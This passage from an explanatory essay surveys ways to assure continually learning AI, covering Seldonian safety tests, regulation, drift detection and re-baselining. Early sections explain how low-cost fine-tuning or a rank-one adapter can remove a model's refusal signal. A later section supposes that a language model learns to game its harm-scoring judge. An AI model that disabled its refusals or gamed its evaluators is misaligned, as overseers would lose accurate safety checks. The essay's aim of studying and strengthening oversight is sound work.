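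Another option is to protect the weights responsible for safety behaviour and let the others learn. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Barez proposes separating "stable" from "plastic" components, but explains that today's models do not allow this because training stores refusals and abilities in the same weights.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They identified about 3% of a chat model's weights that mattered for refusing harmful requests but much less for its general usefulness. Removing those weights badly damaged the refusals. But when the researchers froze them and trained the rest, low-cost fine-tuning could still make the model comply. This can happen because an output depends on all the weights together. Training the other weights can change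 the inputs to the frozen ones, or how later layers use their outputs. The experiment used deliberate attacks on models of that time, so it does not show how quickly ordinary learning would have the same effect.

Adapters have a related weakness. A layer that turns 4,096 numbers into 4,096 others has about 16.8 million weights, which form a matrix W. The smallest common type of adapter adds the product of one column and one row, just 8,192 numbers. Suppose the layer marks harmful requests along one direction in its output, given by a column v of length 1. The adapted layer

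W′ = W − v(vᵀW)

removes that signal completely and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. The adapter has about 0.05% as many numbers as the layer, yet it could disable every refusal that depends on the signal. An adapter is easy to detach, but the developer has to notice the problem first.

Limiting how far each weight may move does not solve this. Suppose the log-odds that a model refuses a request are a weighted sum of 4,096 internal signals, each equal to +1 or −1, and the model refuses 98% of the time. If every weight changes by 0.001 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel out. The log-odds typically shift by about 0.06, and the model still refuses about 98% of the time. If every weight instead changes by 0.001 in the direction that favours compliance, the log-odds fall by about 4.1 and the model refuses only 45% of the time. The two sets of changes are the same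 size by any ordinary measure of distance between weights. Training tends to produce the second kind, because it moves each weight in whichever direction increases the reward.

Barez also suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of its assessed state, and evaluating it again if it drifts too far. The example implies that developers should measure that distance in behaviour, since distance between weights reveals little. He would also like to monitor the internal mechanisms that produce refusals, because these might show damage before behaviour changes, but he says mature methods for tracking them as the model learns do not yet exist.

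For language models, then, bounded adaptation is most convincing when the limit applies to actions and a separate, fixed program enforces it.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets limits of this kind in law. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. A 2026 Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms this date.

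The regulation refers to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Under the safety requirements in Annex III, the control system of such a machine must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings or rules, even while the machine is learning, if this could create a hazard. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time.

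Suppose a warehouse robot learns better ways to stack boxes. It may find new paths for its arm, but a fixed limiter has to keep the arm inside the area that the manufacturer assessed. Engineers can specify that area in metres and check it with sensors. The limit on the task is harder to specify. A robot that learned to drop boxes into place might still be stacking them inside its permitted area, and the manufacturer could rule out dropping only if it had thought of it.

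The rules are stricter if machine learning itself performs a safety function. An independent body must assess any safety component with self-evolving behaviour, according to a European Parliament summary of the law. An example would be a learning camera system that stops the robot when a person comes near.

Under the Machinery Regulation, as under the AI Act, learning that the manufacturer planned does not count as a "substantial modification". An unplanned change counts only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain new protective measures. Whether learning counts as a substantial modification therefore depends heavily on how well the first assessment describes what the machine might learn.

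The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. The European Commission still has to write these requirements, according to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The requirements could specify how precisely a manufacturer has to define a task.

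## The view that the learning procedure should be assured

Assessors can rarely set limits for a classifier or a language model as precise as those on a warehouse robot's arm. On this view, they should instead examine the learning procedure, meaning the algorithm, data rules and acceptance tests that turn experience into an update. If they can show that the procedure rarely releases an unsafe model, they do not have to assess each new model from scratch.

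The FAA expressed a similar idea when it wrote that assurance for learning AI would need to address the learning itself. Under a change control plan, the regulator also approves a method in advance, but the manufacturer does not have to show how often that method would accept a bad version. Supporters of assuring the learning procedure want a proven limit on that rate.

### A limit on how often the procedure fails

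Let D be the data, a the procedure and a(D) the model that the procedure returns. Someone also has to choose a function g that measures unwanted behaviour, so that any value above zero counts as unsafe. If a system may fail in at most 2% of cases, g is its true failure rate minus 2%. The guarantee is

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is a small probability, such as 5%. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed designing algorithms around this condition in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019. They call an algorithm that meets it "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction.

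The probability here describes how the procedure's results vary with the data. If a developer collected many separate data sets and ran the procedure on each, at most about 5% of the runs would return an unsafe model. Any particular model is either safe or unsafe, so δ is not the chance that the model in service is unsafe. The University of Massachusetts (UMass) overview *AI Safety* explains that the guarantee does not demand certainty because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could never act.

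The difference matters to users. Suppose every model the procedure trains is slightly unsafe, and the procedure's final test rejects 95 out of 100. The procedure meets the guarantee, because only 5% of its runs return an unsafe model, but every model that reaches users is unsafe. A low δ is therefore most reassuring when there are other reasons to think most candidates are good.

### The Seldonian algorithm

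The algorithm first splits its data in two. In the regression version, 20% goes to choosing a candidate model and 80% to testing it.

The algorithm then uses the smaller part to look for a model that performs well and will probably pass the test. It can estimate the chance of passing because it already has the test's formula and the number of test cases.

Finally, it runs the safety test, which uses the larger part of the data to calculate an upper bound on g that will be too low at most a fraction δ of the time. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

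The test data must not influence the choice of candidate. If a developer tried hundreds of models on the same data, one of them would probably look safe by luck.

"No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition. This is reasonable for most updates because the old version can stay in service, but less so if the old version has become dangerous, or if there is no old version and someone still has to make a decision. An algorithm that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy the condition, so the guarantee does not ensure that the system will learn anything.

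The guarantee comes entirely from the safety test. An unsafe candidate passes with probability at most δ, however the algorithm found it, so assessors do not need to understand the model's weights. They check that the test is valid, that it measures the right thing and that its data are separate from the data used to find the candidate. Each new version is tested automatically, and assessors review the test's design only once.

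### One update, worked through

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives an upper bound on the average of independent measurements that lie within a known range. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a system failed, the bound is

U = p̂ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m))

where p̂ is the observed failure rate and m is the number of test cases.

Suppose the limit is a 2% failure rate, the developer wants 95% confidence, and the updated model fails in 0.5% of the held-out cases. With 10,000 cases, the second term is √(2.996/20,000), or about 1.2%. The upper bound is about 1.7%, so the update passes. With 5,000 cases and the same observed rate, the second term is about 1.7% and the bound is about 2.2%, so the update does not pass and the old version stays in service. At this failure rate, the developer would need roughly 6,700 cases for the update to pass.

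Hoeffding's inequality is very cautious here. For 3,000 trials without a failure, it gives an upper bound of 2.2%, whereas the exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes gives 0.1%. For 25 failures in 5,000 cases, the exact method gives about 0.7%, so the rejected update would have passed easily. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful when each case produces a score, such as the size of a prediction error, and the distribution of scores is unknown. The developer must choose the method before seeing the results, because picking the better-looking bound afterwards would weaken the guarantee.

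### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues tested their approach on records of 43,303 students in Brazil, predicting each student's average grade over the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exam scores. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, and the gap between the average errors was 0.27 or 0.28 points on a four-point scale. The researchers set their own algorithm to keep the gap within 0.05 points with 95% confidence. Its three variants produced gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 points, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

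Standard regression could also reduce the gap if it included a penalty for unequal errors. The gap was 0.04 with a large penalty but 0.26 with a smaller one, and a user would not know beforehand how large the penalty needed to be. The Seldonian variants stayed within the limit with either penalty.

This experiment used one set of students, so it cannot show how often the procedure fails. In a second experiment, which is better evidence of the failure rate, the researchers ran 250 trials at each of several training set sizes, drawing a new training set each time and training models to predict whether a student's average would exceed 3.0. Under five definitions of fairness, their algorithms violated the constraint in fewer than 5% of trials. Two existing methods designed for fairness each violated at least one of the definitions.

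The guarantee can require a lot of data. On an invented hiring problem, a version that used Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time, while one that used Student's t-test needed about 10,000. The t-test assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is only approximately true, so Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on it "quasi-Seldonian".

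### High-confidence policy improvement

Testing is harder in reinforcement learning because a system's decisions affect what happens next. Records collected under the old policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) do not directly show what would have happened under a new one, and trying the new policy on people could harm them.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses importance sampling to estimate a new policy's performance from the old policy's records. Suppose a shop's old policy showed each visitor offer A or offer B with equal probability, and a candidate policy would show A 90% of the time. A recorded sale after offer A counts 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times, and a sale after offer B counts 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. The weighted average estimates the candidate's sales, even though no visitor has encountered that policy.

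The user sets a minimum performance and a value for δ. The algorithm chooses a candidate policy from one-fifth of the records, then uses the rest to calculate a lower bound on the candidate's performance. It returns the candidate only if the bound reaches the minimum. Unlike a staged release, this procedure exposes nobody to a policy that has not passed its test.

The estimates become less reliable as the number of decisions grows, because the weights multiply. If each visitor received ten offers, a record with offer A every time would have a weight of 1.8^10, or about 357, and the result could depend on a handful of visitors. The method also requires that the old policy varied its choices. If a locked system always showed offer A, its records would contain no evidence about offer B.

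The 2015 method protects only against a fall in the quantity the system is trying to maximise. The 2019 version lets the user specify a separate harm, and Thomas and colleagues tested it on a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. The policy was a calculator that recommends an insulin dose before each meal, using two settings that must suit the patient. A doctor would give a range for each setting, and the calculator would use a different pair of values from those ranges each day. The algorithm could then move to one of 27 narrower sets of ranges, but only with 95% confidence that low blood sugar would not become more common.

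In 200 trials, the constrained algorithm never made low blood sugar more common, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A similar algorithm without the constraint often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised this. The absence of failures in 200 trials supports an upper bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate, well below the 5% allowed.

The experiment suggests a way to address a weakness of the strict view, under which it is impractical to assess a separate release for each patient. The guarantee applies to one person and is based on that person's own records. However, the constraint is relative to the original settings, so if those cause frequent low blood sugar, the new ones may too. The method also needs the settings to vary from day to day, which would expose a real patient to some poor ones, so the doctor's ranges would have to be safe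 to begin with.

### Model developmental safety

A single limit on failures does not stop an update from improving one ability at the expense of another. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Retention-Centric Framework for Continual Learning with Guaranteed Model Developmental Safety*, require a new model to do at least as well as the old one on every task in a protected list:

L_k(w_new) ≤ L_k(w_old) for every protected task k

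Here L_k is the model's expected loss on task k, such as its error rate, and w denotes the model's weights. Most continual learning methods are designed for good average performance, so they may allow a worse result on snow in exchange for a better one on fog, which this requirement forbids.

During training, the method compares the new model with the old one on stored examples of each protected task. If the new model does worse on a task, the method adds a penalty that grows with the size of the drop and disappears once performance recovers. A fixed penalty worked less well because some tasks are harder to preserve than others.

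Li and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using photographs taken from cars. They tried to improve its recognition of one condition or type of scene while protecting its accuracy on four or five others. The table shows how many of five runs preserved accuracy on all the protected tasks, followed by average accuracy on the task they wanted to improve.

| Task to improve | Accuracy before | 100 examples per protected task | 1,000 examples | 2,000 examples | 4,000 examples |
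|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 10.6% | 2 of 5; 93.6% | 3 of 5; 87.2% | 5 of 5; 91.1% | 5 of 5; 87.2% |
| Fog | 39.5% | 0 of 5; 57.2% | 3 of 5; 49.3% | 5 of 5; 43.3% | 5 of 5; 42.8% |
| Overcast sky | 73.6% | 0 of 5; 87.9% | 1 of 5; 78.3% | 3 of 5; 75.6% | 5 of 5; 75.3% |

More protected examples made the old abilities safer but usually left less room for improvement. With 4,000 examples per task, the gain on overcast skies was under two points, smaller than the typical variation between runs. The competing methods almost never preserved every protected task.

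The method also worked on a much larger set of 365 kinds of scene, where it improved recognition of dressing rooms while protecting accuracy on the other 364. The version with a fixed penalty lost accuracy on about 30 of them.

Five successes in five runs is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability, since a procedure that worked only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five about one time in twenty. The mathematical guarantee is also looser than the word "guaranteed" suggests. With five protected tasks, 4,000 examples of each and 95% confidence, it allows the error rate on a task to rise by about five percentage points, plus a further amount that depends on the model's flexibility. One model, updated first for overcast skies and then for fog, lost a little accuracy on snow in the second update.

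Their method has no final step that can stop it from returning a model, but a developer could add a Seldonian safety test. The protected list could also include safety behaviours. For example, CodeBot's developer might require that no update make CodeBot refuse malware requests less often, even if the update made it a better programmer.

### Why a regret bound is not enough

Many online learning algorithms come with a different kind of guarantee, called a regret bound. Regret is the total loss that a system incurs while learning, minus the total loss of the best fixed model that someone could have chosen with hindsight:

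R_T = Σ ℓ_t(w_t) − min_w Σ ℓ_t(w)

Here ℓ_t is the loss on decision t, w_t is the model used for that decision, and the sums run over T decisions. A typical bound on regret grows more slowly than T. If regret is at most √T, the average regret per decision is at most 1/√T, which approaches zero as T grows.

Suppose each harmful decision counts as a loss of 1, and the best fixed model would cause no harm. Over a million decisions, the bound allows 1,000 harmful ones. The system could make 999,000 harmless decisions and then harm the next 1,000 people without exceeding the bound. An average harm rate of 0.1% would not make that acceptable to a hospital.

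Another weakness is that regret compares the system with the best fixed model. If every available model harms at least 3% of patients, a system with zero regret may still harm 3% of them. If the loss combines harm with usefulness, a system can also offset extra harm by being more useful.

Unlike the Seldonian guarantee, some regret bounds hold even if the data change in an arbitrary or hostile way. But regret bounds limit total loss over a period and provide no test that a particular version must pass before people use it. Most reinforcement learning algorithms offer even less because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, they usually have only asymptotic guarantees, which describe what happens as the amount of data grows without limit.

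### Attempts with language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the Seldonian method to language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They trained one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is. They then trained the language model to be helpful while keeping the average harm score of its answers below a limit, with an extra margin to make it more likely to pass the final test, which used held-out prompts.

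With δ set at 10%, they ran the procedure 30 times on the smallest model and never got an unsafe result. That supports an upper bound of about 9.5% on the rate of unsafe results, just under the 10% allowed, though the runs resampled the same data and so were not fully independent. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment provides little evidence that the test would stop a bad model.

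The researchers also tried five increasingly strict limits on a larger model, running each once. Their method met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a final safety test, missed the two strictest. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts, it judged the new method's answer less harmful 46 times and more harmful 29 times. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in fifteen.

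A Seldonian test only accepts or rejects a new version, whereas more recent work allows the new version to be used within limits. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data from a policy already known to be safe to calculate how far an untested policy may depart from it while keeping risk within a chosen tolerance. This resembles bounded adaptation, except that the limit comes from data and a stated level of risk. They tested the method on question answering and biomolecular engineering.

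Other researchers apply statistical tests to the software around a language model. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), a frozen model proposes changes to three of its own operating settings, including how many steps it may take. The agent adopts a change only if it passes a test. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) describes a gate that limits the risk of accepting an edit that makes the system worse by more than a set margin. The paper proves that the loss from wrongly rejecting good edits shrinks exponentially as the validation set grows. It also reports cases where a higher validation score did not lead to better results on new tests.

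These changes are much smaller than the ones Cursor makes to Composer. The main obstacle is meeting the safety test's assumptions. The size of the model matters less, because the test requires only the model's outputs.

### If the procedure changes

The guarantee covers one run of a fixed procedure. Each further run gives an unsafe model another chance to pass, so the probability of error over k updates can reach kδ, as *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) confirmed. The developer can avoid this by spreading a fixed error allowance across the updates, as *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes.

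Changing how the system finds candidates does much less damage. A developer can replace the training algorithm or the reward, and the next safety test will still be valid if its rules stay the same and its data stay separate. That assurance is lost if the system can rewrite the test or read the test data. Guarantees about the learning itself are more fragile. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proves that one standard kind still holds after self-modification only if the models the system can reach remain limited in complexity.

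### If the constraint misses the harm

Someone has to define "unsafe" as a measurable quantity. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not address behaviour that the user never considered. A GPT-4o update trained with a Seldonian algorithm could have satisfied every constraint that OpenAI had written, because none of them measured sycophancy.

A constraint can also target the right harm but measure it inaccurately. In the worked example, suppose an automatic judge detects only 60% of failures. The upper bound of 1.7% on detected failures then corresponds to about 2.9% of all failures, which is over the limit. A developer who knew the judge's error rate could lower the limit on detected failures to 1.2%.

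That correction stops working if training makes the judge less accurate. Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost model in training and in the safety test. Their language model could therefore have learned to write harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless, and testing on new prompts would not reveal this. The GPT-4 comparison is useful because it uses a different judge, but it is not part of the guarantee.

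Their constraint also applies to the average harm score. If 99 answers score −1 and one dangerous answer scores +99, the average is zero and the model meets a limit of zero. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of constraints on expected harm. A developer can avoid the problem by limiting the share of answers above a set level of harm, but will then need far more test cases for rare harms.

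Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove a more general limit. If "improvement" can mean any property of what a program does, no automatic gate can both reject every update that is not an improvement and accept some improvement whenever one is available. The Seldonian approach does not contradict this limit, because it uses a narrower, measurable constraint and allows the algorithm to reject good updates. Its guarantee about the chosen measurement is sound, but people still have to argue that the measurement captures the harm.

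### If the data stop being representative

The safety test relies on future cases resembling the held-out ones. Suppose the updated model in the worked example fails on 30% of a rare kind of request and 0.2% of everything else. If the rare kind makes up 1% of the test cases, the overall failure rate is about 0.5% and the model passes. If it later makes up 10% of requests, the same model fails about 3.2% of the time.

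The update itself can cause such a shift. If CodeBot became slightly easier to persuade, people who wanted malware might start using it more. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may reword them to avoid detection. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* describes a method that corrects for the shift each edit causes and rejects the edit when the evidence is unclear.

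Some of the evidence can still be used when the mix of requests changes. If the developer recorded results separately for each kind of request, and the model's failure rate on each kind has not changed, the developer can recalculate the overall rate for the new mix. But 10,000 test cases would include only about 100 of the rare kind, so the new estimate would be much less precise. If users start making kinds of request that the test did not include, the old results put no bound on how often the model fails on them, and the developer has to collect new cases from the system in service.

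## The view that a learning system should be measured repeatedly against a reference

A Seldonian safety test evaluates one model on the requests people were making when the developer collected the data. Supporters of repeated measurement would let the system keep learning and repeatedly compare it with a reference, which can be fixed data, an earlier version or recorded results. If the comparison shows harmful drift, assessors examine the system again.

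People will therefore sometimes use a version that nobody has assessed. The developer can promise only that repeated measurement will probably detect a harmful change within a certain time, not that every such version is acceptable. The detection delay, which is the time between a harmful change and the alarm, is therefore important.

### Choosing a reference

A sealed test set is a collection of questions with known answers that the developer keeps out of training. Every version of the system answers the same questions, so a clear fall in the score means the system has become worse at them. But the set contains only questions that someone thought of before sealing it. If CodeBot's users move to a new programming language, its score could stay the same while its answers to real requests get worse.

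A developer can run the current system and a stored earlier version on today's requests, and any difference beyond chance must come from the system. The comparison does not show which version is right, and it does not detect outdated advice that both give. The developer also has to preserve the earlier version's memory, tools and settings, and a preserved tool may rely on an outside service that has since changed.

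Recorded behaviour, such as the share of requests that CodeBot refused last March, is the easiest reference to obtain. It may be the only one available to an outsider who cannot run the old version. But people asked for different things in March, so a lower refusal rate now could mean that CodeBot refuses less readily or that fewer people are asking for malware.

### Changed inputs, changed outputs and changed error rates

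A developer can test whether the inputs differ from those in the reference, whether the outputs differ, or whether the system makes more errors. Tests of inputs and outputs are easier to run because they don't require knowing the correct answers. A test of error rates measures harm more directly, but someone has to establish the correct answers.

Inputs can change a great deal without harm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) considers a classifier that separates two kinds of case. If the two kinds look very different, the classifier can still tell them apart after the rarer kind becomes the more common one. If they overlap, the same change can affect its accuracy a lot. In one of the paper's simulations, the classifier's error rate works out at about 13% when a quarter of cases are positive, 26% when three-quarters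 are, and 9% when only a tenth are. With enough data, an input test would raise an alarm whether the share of positive cases rose from a quarter to three-quarters or fell to a tenth, although the fall reduces the error rate.

Harm is also hard to judge by eye. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on handwritten digits and then distorted the images. Moving the digits consistently raised the error rate by ten percentage points, while blurring them or drawing zigzags across them did not, even though moving them arguably looks the least harmful to a person.

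Harm can also grow while the inputs look the same. A new variant of a disease might cause familiar symptoms but need a different treatment, so the right answer for the same patient data would change. Engineers call this concept drift. It would affect CodeBot whenever researchers found a flaw in a popular library, because some code that had been safe to suggest would no longer be safe. An output test would also fail to detect this, since CodeBot's suggestions would not have changed.

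### Comparing two samples

The simplest method compares one sample from the reference with one from the current system. For a measurement such as body temperature, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_now(x)|

Here F(x) is the share of a sample's values at or below x. If 40% of reference patients and 55% of current patients have a temperature of 37°C or lower, D is at least 0.15.

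A developer who tests many measurements has to account for false alarms that occur by chance. With 34 independent measurements and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, at least one would give a false alarm about 83% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 34, which gives each test a false-alarm rate of about 0.15%.

For yes-or-no outcomes, such as refusals, the developer can compare two proportions. Suppose CodeBot refused 99% of harmful requests when assessors tested it, and its developer wants to detect a fall to 97%. The number of prompts needed in each sample is approximately

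n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. For a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, z_α is 1.645. For an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, z_β is 0.842. The formula gives 6.18 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 600 prompts in each sample. A fall from 99.9% to 99.7% requires about 6,200.

Both falls triple the failure rate, and in both cases the test compares about 6 failures with about 18. It takes more prompts to produce that many failures in the safer system. At 100 prompts a day, the developer would need 6 days to test the current version in the first case and 62 in the second. If CodeBot followed Composer's five-hour release cycle, it could go through about 300 versions in 62 days.

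Giving both versions the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed. In the best case, the new version fails on every prompt the old one failed on and on another 2% of prompts, and about 340 prompts would be enough to detect the first fall.

The calculation also assumes that the developer tests only once. If the system never changed, a test with a 5% false alarm rate, repeated every week on new samples, would still have a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year.

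### Cumulative-sum charts

Separate weekly tests also waste evidence, because several slightly bad weeks may each pass. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds them up:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of failures in batch t, and k is an allowance set between the normal and unacceptable numbers of failures per batch. The developer raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h.

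Suppose CodeBot's developer runs 100 new harmful prompts every day, expects one failure a day, and sets k at 2 and h at 5. If the failures over nine days are 1, 0, 2, 1, 3, 2, 4, 3 and 3, S stays at zero for four days and then goes 1, 1, 3, 4, 5. The alarm comes on the ninth day, although no single day's count stood out.

With these settings, a system that still refuses 99% of the time causes a false alarm about once in 2,000 days. If refusals fall to 97%, the alarm comes after about five days on average, and if they fall to 98%, it comes after about twenty. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves that its own method similarly has a shorter expected delay when the change is more harmful.

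Statisticians call the average time to a false alarm the average run length. They want a long average run length and a short detection delay, which *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes as competing objectives. Raising the alarm threshold h makes false alarms rarer but lets a harmful change go undetected for longer.

The figures for CodeBot depend on knowing its original refusal rate. If the true rate were 98.5%, false alarms would be far more frequent. Traditional charts also tend to assume that the data follow a known family of distributions. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops CUSUM-style methods that need much weaker assumptions and still have proven limits on how often false alarms occur.

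### Tests that stay valid when checked continually

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that a developer can check after every case. It raises an alarm only when the error rate has probably risen by more than an agreed tolerance ε:

L_t > U_ref + ε

U_ref is an upper confidence bound on the error rate in the reference data. L_t is a lower confidence bound on the current error rate after t cases. L_t is valid at every t simultaneously, unlike an ordinary bound, which is valid only at one sample size chosen beforehand. If each bound has an error probability of 2.5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

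The guarantee requires independent cases and errors measured on a bounded scale, but it still holds if the inputs keep changing. When Podkopaev and Ramdas repeatedly checked an ordinary 10% bound on accumulating data, its false-alarm rate soon exceeded 10%.

This reliability comes with a longer delay before the alarm. In one experiment, 1,000 reference cases put U_ref about 2.5 percentage points above the observed error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound on the current error rate had to rise about 7.5 points above the original observed rate to trigger the alarm.

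The version for changing data also tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, which can hide a late failure. Suppose a system makes errors in 1% of its first 10,000 cases and 11% of those that follow. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the average does not exceed the 6% limit until after another 10,000 cases, and detecting the excess with confidence takes still more. The developer can instead start a new test at every case and respond to the first alarm from any of them. The guarantee then becomes one about the average time to a false alarm, which is at least 10,000 cases if each test has a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000.

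Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply a related idea to a language model and its stored baseline. Both versions answer the same prompt, and an automatic scorer rates each answer, for example for toxicity. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the two sets of scores differ. After each prompt, the wealth is multiplied by

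[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / e^ε

where b and b′ are the baseline's and the current model's scores, and ε is again a tolerance. A small neural network φ, trained only on earlier prompts, chooses the bet. If the behaviour has not changed by more than the tolerance, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the test raises an alarm at 20. A gambler who gained 1% per prompt would get there after about 300 prompts.

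Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three small chat models to remove their safety training and tested ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3, the test detected the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 prompts. It needed only hundreds of prompts to detect more heavily altered versions, and false alarms stayed below 5%. The fine-tuning was deliberately meant to make the models worse, so changes from ordinary learning might take longer to detect. The test also responds to any change in the scores, so with no tolerance set, a less toxic model would trigger it too.

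### Re-baselining

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that several recent detection methods include no procedure for responding to an alarm. One such procedure is re-baselining, which repeats the assessment on the current version and, if the result is acceptable, makes that version the new reference.

The developer first pauses learning so that the system doesn't change during the assessment. Users can keep the current version if the problem looks minor, or go back to the previous one. The developer then takes a snapshot of the whole system, because a snapshot of CodeBot's weights alone would miss a memory or saved tool that had caused the change.

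Assessors then repeat the original tests on a copy of the system and discard it afterwards, so that the tests leave nothing in the system's memory. They also need new tests for whatever has changed since the last assessment. If CodeBot now writes database code for hospitals, repeating last year's questions will not show that it is safe there.

Evaluators compare the system's results with those of the last accepted version and the original, since several small losses may add up. They should also run the reference version on current requests, because restoring it will not help if it fails too.

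The developer then has three main choices. It can accept the new version and resume learning from there. If the problem is limited to one use, such as hospital databases, it can exclude that use and keep the rest. Otherwise it can restore an earlier version. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Barez proposes a log of what the system learned. After a restore, this log could help the developer retrain the system without the experience that caused the harm and so recover some of the useful lessons.

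Barez also wants evaluators to state how long they expect their results to remain valid. A fixed expiry date would force an assessment even when no alarm had sounded, which matters because every detector misses some kinds of change. But re-baselining can hide a problem, because a developer who accepts a refusal rate of 97% and resets the chart will get no further alarm while the rate stays at that level.

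### The US Navy framework

In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023), Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues built much of this into a design for the US Navy, which wants software that can track activity on aircraft carrier decks. Several image classifiers each give an answer, and a manager program combines the answers according to how reliable it rates each classifier.

Every classifier has two sets of weights. The active set learns from new images, and the reserve set changes only when the active set replaces it. Three conditions must hold for that to happen:

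- A human supervisor approves, unless the operator has switched this requirement off.
- The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
- The old weights fail the standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and the operator has told the system to maximise performance.

A monitor also runs a stored test set to check that the classifiers have not forgotten earlier skills. If it finds a problem, it can notify users, start retraining or shut the system down.

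The experiments used a much simpler setting than a carrier deck. Goodman and colleagues rotated small images of handwritten digits. One classifier, trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees, got every image right at 10 to 20 degrees but only 22% right at 90 to 120 degrees. When the images turned steadily by 10 degrees per time step, retraining made no significant difference. In a second set of trials, which they describe as slower change, retraining with rapid replacement of old data kept accuracy higher for longer. Those trials used steps of 5 to 20 degrees, so it is not clear that speed explains the difference. They ran each set only three times.

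The design has a weakness that such experiments might not reveal. The monitor cannot measure accuracy on unlabelled live images, so it relies on measures of trust, including the classifiers' own confidence. The retraining program also adds confidently labelled images to the training data. A classifier that is confidently wrong could therefore learn from its mistake while the monitor reports high confidence. Confidence and accuracy rose and fell together in the experiments, but further learning could weaken that link.

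Goodman and colleagues also planned a component to predict future performance and another to certify that the system would keep meeting its requirements. They left experiments on both for later work.

### AEGIS

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed design for medical AI. In each round, the developer adds newly labelled cases to the training data and trains a candidate model. The main comparison uses a "Golden" test set that never changes and is never used for training. The newest cases serve as a second test set before they join the training data.

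The software places the candidate model in one of four categories: approve, approve with extra monitoring, send to clinicians for review, or reject. It separately determines whether to raise an alarm about the model already in use, so a hospital can learn that its current model is at risk even when the candidate is not good enough to replace it.

In the first demonstration, a simple model identified sepsis in intensive-care patients. The Golden set contained 4,067 patients. A candidate was rejected if its sensitivity was below 65%. Otherwise, it went to clinicians if its sensitivity was below 66% or more than 1.5 percentage points below the original 72.3%. The drift score came from Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on 34 measurements.

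| Round | New data | Sensitivity | Drift score | Decision on candidate | Alarm about released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Same hospital | 72.3–75.3% | 0.00 | Approve | No |
| 6 | Second hospital | 80.9% | 0.41 | Approve with extra monitoring | No |
| 7 | Clean test batch, but other-hospital data mixed into training | 70.2% | 0.00 | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 69.7% | 1.00 | Approve | Yes |
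| 9 | Clean records | 82.4% | 0.03 | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | 1.00 | Reject | Yes |

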